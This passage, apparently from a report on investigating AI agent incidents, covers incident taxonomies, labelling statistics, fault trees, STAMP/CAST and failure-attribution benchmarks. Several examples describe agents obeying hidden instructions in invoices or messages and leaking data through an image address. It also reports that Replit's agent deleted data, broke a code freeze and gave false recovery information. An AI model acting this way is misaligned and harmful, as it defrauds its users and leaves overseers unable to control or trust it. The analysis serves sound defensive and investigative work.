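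This design only reduces overlap between labels, although its developers write that it "eliminates label overlap". They place unauthorised access on two different axes, describing it as a harmful consequence in their introduction and as a form of agent behaviour in their account of the taxonomy. Their example of a model's output also gives a category of harm as the risk source and a failure mode as the harm. Software can catch this second kind of error because each axis has its own list of permitted answers, whereas a flat list permits every category.

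Overlap within an axis is a bigger problem. Replit's agent deleted data without confirmation, violated an ordered freeze and gave false information about recovery. All three are failure modes in *AgentDoG*, but its annotation method keeps only one primary label per axis.

The axes also leave out part of the invoice fraud. The possible risk sources are the user's input, what the agent observes, outside tools and the agent's own reasoning. None of these covers the clerk who approved the payment or the missing rule about phone calls, and adding more axes about the agent would not cover them either.

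### Diagnosing each axis

The developers tested their models on 500 synthetic logs, half of them safe and half unsafe. Four language models from different families each classified every log as safe or unsafe and gave it one primary label per axis. The majority answer went into the answer key, and people settled ties.

Two human experts examined each of the 227 logs where the four models disagreed about safety, and a third resolved any disagreement between them. People checked only a random fifth of the other 273 logs. But the models can agree that a run was unsafe and still disagree about how the agent failed, so some disputed failure modes probably received little human attention.

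| Axis | Best AgentDoG model | Best general model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 82.0% | 41.6% | 12.5% |
| Failure mode | 32.4% | 22.4% | 7.1% |
| Real-world harm | 59.2% | 38.0% | 10.0% |

Recognising that something went wrong is much easier than identifying what. One AgentDoG model told safe runs from unsafe ones with 92.8 per cent accuracy, but no model found the right failure mode in even a third of the unsafe runs. None could therefore have got all three labels right in a third of them either.

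The single-label rule may explain part of the low score for failure modes. If a run contains three failure modes but the answer key includes only one, a model that names either of the others is marked wrong. The developers did not test this, but they could by having reviewers list every failure mode that fits.

The high score for risk sources also calls for some caution. The training and test logs came from the same kind of generator, although with different tools, so the AgentDoG models, unlike the general models, had trained on examples of how it tends to plant each risk. Newer general models may also do better than the ones tested.

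### One answer on some axes, several on others

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and gave each incident three kinds of label:

- one of four risk levels based on the EU's AI Act
- one causal tag, which combines the responsible entity (human or AI system), the intention and the timing
- one or more of seven domains and 25 subdomains

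A single risk level is reasonable because the levels form a scale. The single causal tag is more of a problem because, in the invoice fraud, an annotator would have to choose between a human who acted intentionally and an AI system that did not.

Allowing two complete tags, one for the outsider and one for the agent, would solve this better than allowing several answers to each of the three questions, because it would keep each party's answers together. With several answers per question, the record would contain "human", "AI system", "intentional" and "unintentional" without showing who intended what.

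Zhang and colleagues labelled 2,285 incidents to train and test their classifier. A language model suggested labels, two experts reviewed each incident and a third settled disagreements. The experts' kappa was 0.74, but people who see the same suggestions will probably agree more often than people who label without any.

The model that then labelled the whole collection chose the right entity in 80 per cent of test incidents but the right risk level in only 54 per cent. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the labels for aggregate analysis, not for judging individual cases. Because the risk-level labels are so often wrong, even the totals for each level need correction.

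### Thirteen severity scales

A yes-or-no label for financial loss treats a loss of €50 and a loss of €50 million alike. The MIT tracker avoids this by rating severity separately for 13 types of harm, which are in effect 13 axes with five possible answers each. A fraud that takes a pensioner's savings can receive a high rating for both financial loss and psychological harm, and nobody has to decide which harm was the main one.

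The levels are ordered, but the distances between them are not known to be equal. Adding levels together would be a mistake, because two incidents at the second level do not equal one at the fourth. It is safer to count, for each type of harm, how many incidents reach at least a given level.

Arcola AI built and runs the language-model software that produces the ratings. MIT reports that the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting article. MIT also warns that the scale misses harm that builds up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Each event could be negligible by itself even if the total harm is large.

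### Four questions in VERIS

Cybersecurity analysts have long recorded incidents on separate axes. VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) has four main axes, and an analyst can record several values on each. The questions below follow MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

| Axis | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whose actions affected the asset? | External, internal, partner |
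| Action | What actions affected the asset? | Malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error, environmental |
| Asset | Which assets were affected? | Servers, user devices, people and others |
| Attribute | How was the asset affected? | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |

The VERIS project's introductory guide works through an invented case of espionage. An outsider sends an employee a phishing message with malware in the attachment. When the employee opens it, the malware records the employee's password, which the outsider uses to enter a server and steal documents. The analyst records that the incident involved social engineering, malware and hacking, and lists a person, a user device and a server as affected assets. A single-label record might have contained only "phishing".

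The method also works at scale. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses VERIS to combine data from almost a hundred contributors. In an example from Verizon's *Appendices* (2024), five breaches each involve social engineering, hacking and malware, so the shares on the action axis add up to 300 per cent.

VERIS's structure suits records of agent failures better than its categories do. Its "error" category could cover the accidental deletion by Replit's agent, which catalogues of attacks leave out. But none of its three categories for known actors is meant for AI agents. One analyst might label Replit's agent internal, because SaaStr was using it, and another might label it a partner, because Replit supplied it. The actor axis would need a new value for AI agents before anyone could use it to count their failures.

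### Separating a flaw's name from its type

Software security also separates a flaw's identity from its type. A CVE identifier names one vulnerability, while a CWE entry describes a type of weakness that may occur in thousands of products. Two code-injection flaws in different programs have different CVE identifiers but can share a CWE type. If an analyst later corrects the type, the identifier stays the same, so older reports still refer to the right flaw.

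According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the AI Incident Database modelled its identifiers partly on CVE. Stable identifiers suit agent failures, whose labels often change as investigators learn more, as happened with the Claude break-ins. An editor can change the recorded cause without creating a new incident.

Before counting labels, analysts also have to decide which reports describe the same incident. In a test, RiskNet's grouping software produced 476 groups from 351 real incidents. If an incident is split across groups, its labels are counted more than once, which inflates the count for every category it fits.

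### Comparing two sets of labels

When two people may each choose several labels, asking whether they chose the same one no longer works. The Jaccard index measures how much their sets overlap:

*J*(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| ÷ |*X* ∪ *Y*|

The index divides the number of labels that both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder chooses {injection, permissions} and the other chooses {injection, supply chain}, they share one label out of three, so the index is 1/3. It ranges from 0, when the sets have no labels in common, to 1, when they are identical.

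*When AI Fails, What's Next?* applied this measure to labels for what organisations and authorities did after AI incidents, such as investigating the cause or compensating users. Two annotators labelled the same 300 records, choosing up to five of 32 categories for each. Neither could see the other's labels or those the language model GPT-5-mini had already given the records.

| Comparison | Labels in common | Labels chosen by at least one | Jaccard index | Identical sets |
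|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 931 | 1,417 | 0.66 | 27% |
| Model and annotator 1 | 941 | 1,242 | 0.76 | 48% |
| Model and annotator 2 | 1,059 | 1,306 | 0.81 | 55% |

These indices pool all the records before dividing, so records with many labels count for more. Computing the index for each record and then averaging gives 0.68, 0.78 and 0.83 instead.

The annotators' agreement looks much better when measured by individual decisions. Each made 300 × 32 = 9,600 yes-or-no decisions, and they differed on only 486 (1,417 − 931). They agreed on 95 per cent of decisions, mostly because both left the same boxes empty, but they chose identical sets of labels for barely a quarter of the records.

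RiskNet has the same problem in a more extreme form. Its accuracy figure for subdomains is the share of yes-or-no decisions that are right. If an incident fits two of the 25 subdomains, a model that assigned no labels would still score 92 per cent. One model without special training had an accuracy of 83 per cent, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.07 out of 1. The model that labelled the full collection scored 93 per cent and 0.58.

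Each coder's total can be calculated from the published figures, because any two coders' totals add up to the number of labels they shared plus the number that at least one of them chose. The three comparisons give 1,083 labels for annotator 1, 1,265 for annotator 2 and 1,100 for the model. Of the 486 labels that only one of the two annotators chose, annotator 2 chose 334, or 69 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how readily to add a label.

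These results are limited because the annotators worked from the language model's summaries of what organisations did, not from the news articles, and saw only the category names, without definitions or rules for separating them. The study therefore shows how consistently people interpret the names, and clear definitions might have raised agreement. The model's closer match with each annotator does not prove its labels were right.

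### Measuring which labels go together

A count of how often two labels occur together is hard to interpret alone, because common labels will often coincide by chance. Lift compares the actual number with the number expected if the labels were unrelated. With *N* incidents, *A*ᵢ and *A*ⱼ for the any-label counts of two categories, and *C*ᵢⱼ for the incidents that carry both labels:

lift = *N* × *C*ᵢⱼ ÷ (*A*ᵢ × *A*ⱼ)

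Suppose 40 of 100 records are labelled prompt injection, 20 are labelled memory poisoning and 16 have both labels. If the two labels were unrelated, 40 per cent of the 20 memory-poisoning records, or 8, would also be labelled prompt injection. The lift is 16 ÷ 8 = 2, so the labels occur together twice as often as expected. A lift of 1 would mean no association, and a lift below 1 would mean the labels occur together less often than expected.

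The measure changes which pairs stand out in the 100 software advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled.

| Pair | Advisories with both | Expected by chance | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain (44) and excessive agency (20) | 12 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Prompt injection (18) and excessive agency (20) | 10 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Prompt injection (18) and improper output handling (12) | 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

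A developer deciding what to check after finding an injection flaw learns more from the last row than from the first, although the first has the largest count. Lift does not show whether either flaw led to the other.

It is also meaningless for some collections. AgentDoG chose the risk source, failure mode and harm independently when generating each synthetic log, so before it filtered out faulty logs, every pair of categories from different axes had an expected lift of about 1. The logs can help train a classifier, but they can't show which risks usually lead to which harms.

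### Adding labels too freely

If nothing discourages extra labels, a cautious coder will tick every label that might apply. A label then means only "possibly relevant", and its count rises even if the incidents haven't changed. Annotator 2 averaged 4.2 labels per record, close to the limit of five.

A limit of five labels per incident is crude because it removes a well-supported label from an incident that has six, yet allows four doubtful labels on an incident with one real cause. A better rule is to require evidence for each label, such as a quotation or a log line, and to set a minimum standard for each category, as the Agent Incident Registry does for the ASI codes.

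Coders should also separate weaknesses that contributed to the harm from those that were only present at the time. For example, the property company in the invoice fraud may also have had poor passwords. Unless those passwords made the loss more likely or larger, coders should record them as something to fix, not as a cause of this incident.

### Blanks that people read as "no"

An empty box can mean that a coder ruled something out, found no evidence either way or forgot the question. An analyst who sees the MIT tracker's "negligible" rating, for instance, can't tell whether a harm was small or no journalist mentioned it.

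Verizon treats "unknown" as unmeasured and leaves those incidents out of the sample for that question. It counts "other", because the analyst knew the answer but had no category for it. Leaving out the unknowns can change the result a lot. If permissions were excessive in 30 of 100 incidents, not excessive in 10 and unknown in 60, the share with excessive permissions would be 75% without the unknowns and 30% with them.

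| Treatment of the unknowns | Share with excessive permissions |
|---|---|
| Count them as "no" | 30% |
| Leave them out | 75% |
| Count them as "yes" | 90% |

Leaving unknown cases out of the percentage is more honest than counting them as "no", but it can still mislead. Reporters are more likely to mention an agent's permissions when those permissions caused trouble, so the true share may be well below 75 per cent. The form should offer "yes", "no" and "unknown" for every question, and analysts should publish the number of unknowns with any percentage. If nearly every answer is unknown, they should not publish a percentage.

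### Correlations that come from the rules

Some labels appear together because software or a coding manual pairs them. A script in Verizon's public code for VERIS adds "web application" as an affected asset whenever an analyst records a web application as the route of a hack. This is a sensible way to save work and prevent gaps, but it can raise the lift between the two labels. If 10 of 100 incidents have that route and no other incident has that asset, the lift is 100 × 10 ÷ (10 × 10) = 10, all of it due to the script.

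Written rules can have the same effect. The scheme in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* puts court-ordered damages in both a legal and a financial category. If coders follow that rule, the two categories will seem closely linked even if courts rarely order damages in other kinds of case. The study's annotators did not see the rule, so it cannot explain their labels.

A database should mark each label as either observed in the evidence or added by a rule, so that analysts don't mistake such links for discoveries. Analysts can then leave out the added labels when they calculate lift. They should also leave out pairs of labels that the definitions require.

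### Rare combinations that look like patterns

Several axes quickly produce more combinations than there are incidents. The main categories of VERIS form 315 combinations of actor, action, asset and attribute. AgentDoG has 1,120 combinations but only 250 unsafe test logs, so at least 870 combinations have no example. In such a small set, a missing combination is almost no evidence that that kind of failure can't happen.

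A combination with one example can be even more misleading. Suppose two labels each appear in 2 of 100 records, and one record has both. If the labels were unrelated, the expected number of shared records would be 0.04, so the lift is 25. Yet unrelated labels this rare would still share at least one record about 4 per cent of the time. An analyst who checked 50 such pairs should expect about two to show a lift of at least 25 by chance.

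Verizon does not analyse samples smaller than five, and for samples smaller than 30 it gives only ranges or comparisons. By that standard, the lift of 4.6 in the software advisories is good evidence that prompt injection and improper output handling occur together, but the exact figure is unreliable because only 12 advisories had the output-handling label. An analyst who finds a surprising pair should also test it on incidents not used in the search, such as those from the following year.

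### The invoice fraud on separate axes

A record that follows these rules need not be long. The company might fill it in like this:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How did it begin? | Hidden instructions in an invoice | The PDF |
| Who contributed, and was it deliberate? | Outsider, yes; agent, no; clerk, no | The email, the agent's log and an interview with the clerk |
| Which layers were at fault? | Model; context and memory; tools and permissions; human oversight; organisation | The agent's log and settings, the approval record and the company's payment rules |
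| Did a filter check the attachment? | Unknown | The company kept no filter log |
| What harm followed? | Financial loss of €18,000 | The bank statement |

The second row pairs each person or system with its intention, and the fourth prevents readers from taking a missing log as proof that no filter existed. The answers do not show that the false note came before the clerk's approval, or that the clerk relied on the note. VERIS has a similar gap, and Verizon lists a way to record the sequence of events as the main new feature under consideration for version 2.0.

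## Recording causes and the order of events

Two incidents can have the same labels even though a cause essential to one mattered much less in the other. Suppose a second property company uses the same kind of agent as the company in the €18,000 invoice fraud. In March, a manager stops requiring the clerk's approval for payments to any supplier that the agent's notes list as verified. In April, an outsider posing as the lift contractor enters new bank details on the company's supplier form, and the agent saves them with a note that they are verified. In May, the outsider sends an invoice for €10,000. The PDF contains a hidden instruction to add an €8,000 late fee, and the agent pays €18,000.

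A coder could give both frauds the same five labels: prompt injection, excessive permissions, corrupted memory, inadequate oversight and financial fraud.

| | Original invoice fraud | Fraud at the second company |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Hidden text; new bank details and false note; clerk's approval | End of approvals; new bank details and false note; hidden text |
| Loss without the hidden text | None | €10,000 |
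| Loss if staff had phoned the real contractor about the new bank details | None | None |

A filter that caught all hidden text would have prevented the whole loss at one company and less than half of the loss at the other. A phone call would have prevented both losses, but nobody could work out either of these facts from the labels.

### Events, conditions and links

A causal record consists of events and conditions joined by links. An event happens at a particular time, like the clerk's approval, while a condition lasts, like the agent's permission to edit bank details. Each link is a claim that one of them helped to bring about another, and the record gives the evidence for that claim and the investigator's confidence in it. For the original fraud, part of the record might look like this:

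| Cause | Effect | Evidence for the link | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the invoice | Agent changes the bank details | The change follows the reading of the PDF in the log, and never happens in 20 reruns without the text | High |
| Permission to edit supplier records | Agent changes the bank details | The agent's settings | High |
| False note about a phone call | Clerk approves the payment | The clerk's recollection a month later | Medium |
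| No rule that staff must phone | Clerk approves the payment | The company's written rules | Low |

The confidence level applies to the causal link between events. It is certain that the company had no rule about phone calls and that the clerk approved the payment, but much less certain that the clerk would have followed such a rule on a busy day.

A timeline alone doesn't show which events caused others. The case studies in MITRE ATLAS, for example, list an attack's steps in order, but a later step may not have depended on an earlier one.

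Software could collect some of the links while the agents run. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for keeping evidence about multi-agent systems, connects messages, tool calls and memory entries with typed links such as "read", "wrote" and "invoked". It records an agent's explanation of its own behaviour as a document with no causal links, because such explanations are unreliable. Under that rule, the record would include the Replit agent's statement about "panicking" but would not link it to the deletion as a cause.

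Automatic links quickly make the graph unmanageable unless it is pruned, because anything in an agent's context could have influenced anything it did afterwards. A "read" link shows that the agent had the hidden text in its context, but an investigator still has to find out whether the text affected what the agent did.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a harmful outcome and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

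*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of a lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see fish. The lock's operator can also watch the camera. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

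A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the outcome. It is minimal if removing any one failure means it is no longer enough. The lock has two minimal cut sets, {electricity fails} and {public fails, operator fails}.

The same method works for an agent that might leak a company's secrets. Suppose a leak needs two conditions and one of two triggers, with these probabilities for a given week:

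- A: the agent reads hostile text that it obeys (0.2)
- B: the agent has access to secrets (0.5)
- C: the agent has an open channel for sending data out (0.4)
- D: the agent misreads an ordinary task and sends the secrets by mistake (0.01)

The leak happens if B and C hold and either A or D occurs, so the minimal cut sets are {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}. If the four are independent, the probability that at least one trigger occurs is 1 − (0.8 × 0.99) = 0.208, and the risk of a leak is

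0.208 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0416

| Change | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0416 |
| Remove A (hostile text) | 0.0020 |
| Remove D (misread task) | 0.0400 |
| Remove B (access to secrets) or C (open channel) | 0 |
| Halve A | 0.0218 |
| Halve C | 0.0208 |

In this illustrative example, "prompt injection" is a reasonable label for most of the leaks but an incomplete guide to repairs. Removing all hostile text would cut the risk by about 95 per cent, but no filter catches everything, and one that stops half of the hostile text reduces the risk slightly less than closing half of the channels. Closing every channel would also prevent leaks caused by misread tasks, which a filter for hostile text would not affect.

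Independence is a strong assumption. If every agent with an open channel also has access to secrets, perhaps because one default setting grants both, B and C are both true with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the risk doubles to 0.0832. If the company never grants both to the same agent, the risk is zero. Attackers may also choose their targets. If half of the agents with both secrets and an open channel encounter hostile text, the risk rises to about 0.10, even if the average rate of exposure across all agents is still 0.2.

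Removing C reduces the risk to zero in all these cases, because C belongs to every minimal cut set. This holds whatever the probabilities are, but only if the tree is correct. In EchoLeak, the data would have left through the address of an image, a route that a list of "outbound channels" could easily omit.

Using the wrong gate can do more damage than a poor estimate. The University of York's assessment of FLAGPT, a language-model tool that draws fault trees, warns that a wrong AND gate suggests a backup that doesn't exist, while a wrong OR gate makes a system look more fragile than it is. In the leak example, joining A and D with AND would lower the calculated risk to 0.0004, about a hundredth of the correct figure. Joining B and C with OR would raise it to about 0.146.

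### Which causes were at work in one incident

Minimal cut sets describe the ways a system could fail. After a leak, the investigator wants to know what caused that particular leak, and the obvious test is whether it would have happened without a given cause.

This test fails when more than one cause was sufficient on its own. Suppose the agent read hostile text and also misread its task in the same run, and either would have caused the leak. The leak would still have happened without the hostile text, so the test rules out the hostile text as a trigger. It rules out the misread task for the same reason, which leaves the leak with no trigger.

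Caltais and colleagues apply three definitions of "actual cause" from the work of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which handle such cases. Under two of them, every member of every minimal cut set that occurred is an actual cause, so the hostile text and the misread task both count. Under the third, the two triggers count only as a pair. All three definitions suggest that an investigator should not delete a cause from the record just because another would have done the same damage.

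Caltais and colleagues also show that two trees with identical cut sets can have different actual causes. The trees may place intermediate steps differently, and each such step, like the failure of both alerts at the lock, is a real event that someone could have interrupted. A complete list of dangerous combinations therefore cannot replace a record of how the causes were connected.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

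An investigator also needs to know where to look for causes and which records to request. Ezell and colleagues drew on methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation and linked each group of causes to the evidence that could confirm it.

| Group | What it covers | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback; learning methods; the developer's standing instructions; scaffolding | Standing instructions; scaffolding logs; technical documents; logs of changes between versions |
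| Contextual factors | The task; the tools; the information the agent receives or lacks | User's prompts; outside material the agent read; each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The agent's written reasoning, actions and timestamps help identify system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of harm, but system and contextual factors give rise to them. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to classify observable mistakes, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

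In the invoice fraud, the agent may have failed at understanding, if it took the hidden text for an instruction from the company, or at decision-making, if it recognised the text as the contractor's and changed the bank details anyway. Better marking of outside text might help in the first case, while the second needs a stricter rule about whose requests the agent may carry out. Ezell and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the public evidence about EchoLeak. To resolve it, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences. Even the reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

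A single system factor can include several causes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. A record that listed only "training" as the cause would not show that these changes may have interacted.

Logs also have to be kept until someone needs them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could have nothing stored. At the second property company, the agent saved the false bank details in April and made the payment in May. With 30-day retention, the log of how those details got into the agent's memory could be deleted before anyone noticed the loss. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent handles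 risky work such as financial decisions.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, urges insurers to push for incident reports that cover all three groups. It notes that part of the causal trail may lie in systems the insured company does not control, and it recommends aviation's practice of studying the organisational decisions behind a technical failure. Ezell and colleagues' three groups mostly concern the agent and its immediate surroundings, so they help less with the clerk's approval or the missing rule about phone calls.

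### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a model of accidents that starts from the organisation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* explains that STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations and operators constrain the technical process. Each level sends commands down and receives feedback from below. Accidents happen when a necessary constraint is missing or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late.

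CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for applying this model to a past accident. The investigator draws the control structure and asks what each person or component in it was responsible for, what they did, and why that made sense given the information they had. Finally, the investigator looks for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication between departments.

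Applied to the original invoice fraud, the analysis could begin like this:

| Controller | What it had to ensure | Inadequate control | Missing or wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Staff confirm new bank details | No rule about phone calls | No report of how often the agent changed bank details |
| Clerk | Payments go to the right account | An approval based on the agent's note | The note came from the agent whose work the clerk was checking |
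| Agent's software | Only authorised people can change supplier records | No limit on edits prompted by outside text | No record of where an instruction came from |

The approval step worked as the company had designed it, but the clerk's only evidence came from the process under review, so a more careful clerk might have approved the payment too. An investigator looking for a broken part would probably miss this flaw and stop at the AI model that followed the text or the clerk who approved the payment. An independent source of feedback, such as a call to the contractor, addresses the flaw directly. Replit's code freeze also fits this accident model well, because nothing in the platform enforced Lemkin's command.

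Under STAMP, almost any accident looks preventable with one more control, and two investigators may draw the control structure differently. STAMP also gives no probabilities, so a company choosing between two safeguards may learn more from a fault tree. CAST is better suited to explaining why a safeguard was missing or why people trusted one that didn't work.

A related method called STPA lets companies use the same model before anything goes wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to the most advanced AI systems and noted that their developers' safety frameworks did not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

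### Fault trees drawn by a language model

All these methods take time, which makes automation attractive. In an early trial, *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe the trial as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis.

The approach could produce draft trees for thousands of old incidents, but Mylius presents it as useful only if its shortcomings are kept in mind. The main shortcoming is probably the source material. If a news report omits an agent's permissions, a model can only guess at them, and a plausible guess looks the same in the finished tree as a documented fact. Such a tree is a list of hypotheses for an investigator to check. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a later tool that sorts reports in the AI Incident Database into MIT's risk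 categories. That task is easier because reports often include the category of harm but usually omit causal links.

### How well models find the decisive step

Researchers have tested automated attribution more rigorously on agent logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task, in which a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures of multi-agent systems. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best method at first identified the responsible step in only about 14 per cent of these failures.

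Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, on Who&When. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built another benchmark from 220 failed runs and varied how much of each run the model was given.

| Test | Right agent or component | Right step |
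|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs (about 9 steps), best results | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs (about 29 steps), best results | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The best models therefore find the right step in about half of the short runs and two-fifths of the long ones. This is far better than chance, which is about 3 per cent for a run of 29 steps, but too unreliable to fill in a causal record without review. The exact ranking of models means little because, judging by the percentages, the test set appears to contain 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log changes a score by 3.6 points.

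Chen and colleagues' comparison is more useful for deciding what to log. Using the same method of analysis, they raised step accuracy from 17 to 30 per cent by adding the agents' inputs, the agents' settings and the system's design to the agents' outputs. They also judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone in at least 21 per cent of the original Who&When cases. Some of the low scores on that benchmark may therefore be due to missing evidence.

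Models may also detect more than they report. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of seven small models as they processed the logs. For the largest model, a version of Qwen, the probe found the right step in 47.6 per cent of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. This method requires access to the model's internals and a set of failures with known causes, so it suits developers better than outside investigators.

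### Whether there is one decisive step

Both benchmarks accept only one step as the answer, so they have the same problem as a single-label record. Suppose one agent invents a sales figure at step 3, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 5. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Who&When labels the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome, which is step 3. Chen and colleagues label the step where failure became inevitable and hold the checker responsible for a missed correction, so their answer is step 5. A model that gave the same answer on both benchmarks would be wrong on at least one of them.

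*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts agree when they can mark more than one step as a cause. Three specialists independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. Some of this disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect them to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

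In and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated language models by accepting only one right answer. They asked each model for several answers, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared this ranking with the experts' votes. On short runs, the best model scored 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for random guesses. On longer runs, which averaged 33 steps, the best score was 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guesses. The single-answer design therefore explains part of the poor performance, but long runs remain hard even when several answers count as right.

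The experts' votes are more informative in a causal record than a forced consensus. A step that all three experts marked should get a high confidence rating, while a step that only one marked can stay in the record with a lower rating and the reason for it.

### Rerunning the agent without the suspected cause

An expert or a model reading a finished log can see what happened before the failure but cannot easily tell from the log alone whether an earlier step caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about causes need an experiment. The investigator restores the agent to a point mid-run, changes only the suspected cause, lets the agent continue and compares the results with those of an unchanged run.

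To test whether the white text caused the invoice fraud, the company could restore the agent to the moment before it read the PDF, delete the text, and run it again. Since models vary from run to run, the company would have to repeat the test. If the agent changed the bank details in 19 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, the company would have good evidence that the text caused the change. Anthropic ran a similar test when it restarted the Mythos 5 run with and without a reminder about scope.

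Shah's software automates such tests by making an agent redo one decision at a time and measuring how often the bad outcome still occurs. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden demand for a refund, and the agent decides to grant it and then calls the refund tool. A log viewer would draw attention to the tool call, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which redoing the decision still prevents the bad outcome.

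Compound failures need a more complex calculation. Shah tested it on a simulated failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. The published result implies that each step goes wrong again 30 per cent of the time when it is redone.

- If both steps stay as they were, the failure is certain. If both are redone, its probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two steps together therefore account for 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.
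- Redoing one step while the other stays wrong lowers the probability from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Adding the effects of both steps gives 1.4, which is more than the total.
- Redoing one step when the other is already being redone lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.09, an effect of only 0.21.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages the two effects. Each step gets (0.7 + 0.21) ÷ 2 = 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45. These shares are a poor guide to repairs, as is an equal split of financial losses among causes.

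A looser test can identify a step as a cause when it isn't one. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections for a step, and counts the step as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. If an irrelevant change has a 10 per cent chance of being followed by success just because the agent does better on another attempt, the chance of at least one success in five proposals is 41 per cent. Comparing the results with unchanged reruns would reveal these chance successes.

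Experiments can also reveal causes that people reading a log would miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which a model saw the same false claim presented either as its own earlier thought or as coming from another source, such as a user or a tool. The model openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claim was presented as coming from another source.

### When a restored run is not the same run

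An agent restored from a saved state may not behave as the original did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so a model's variability could not affect the results. The copies behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

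The saved files were identical, but they did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Five copies of the same state matched every time, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. All the differences disappeared once the researchers also saved the position.

The task's final result was the same throughout, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does. Their experiment is a good reason to compare an unchanged restored run with the original before drawing conclusions, but it doesn't show that earlier replay studies were wrong.

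Some incidents cannot be replayed. Shah tested the software only with simulated tools, because real refunds and database deletions have consequences. Companies that rent a model over the internet may get different answers to identical requests, and the provider may have withdrawn the version involved. It is also impossible to recreate the clerk's state of mind when the approval seemed reasonable.

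### The evidence that causal claims need

Public reports rarely contain enough evidence for a causal record. For example, safeguard outcomes are missing for 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes the same difficulty in the AI Incident Database. Outsiders nearly always know what a system was for and can often find out what technology it used, but they seldom know exactly why it failed.

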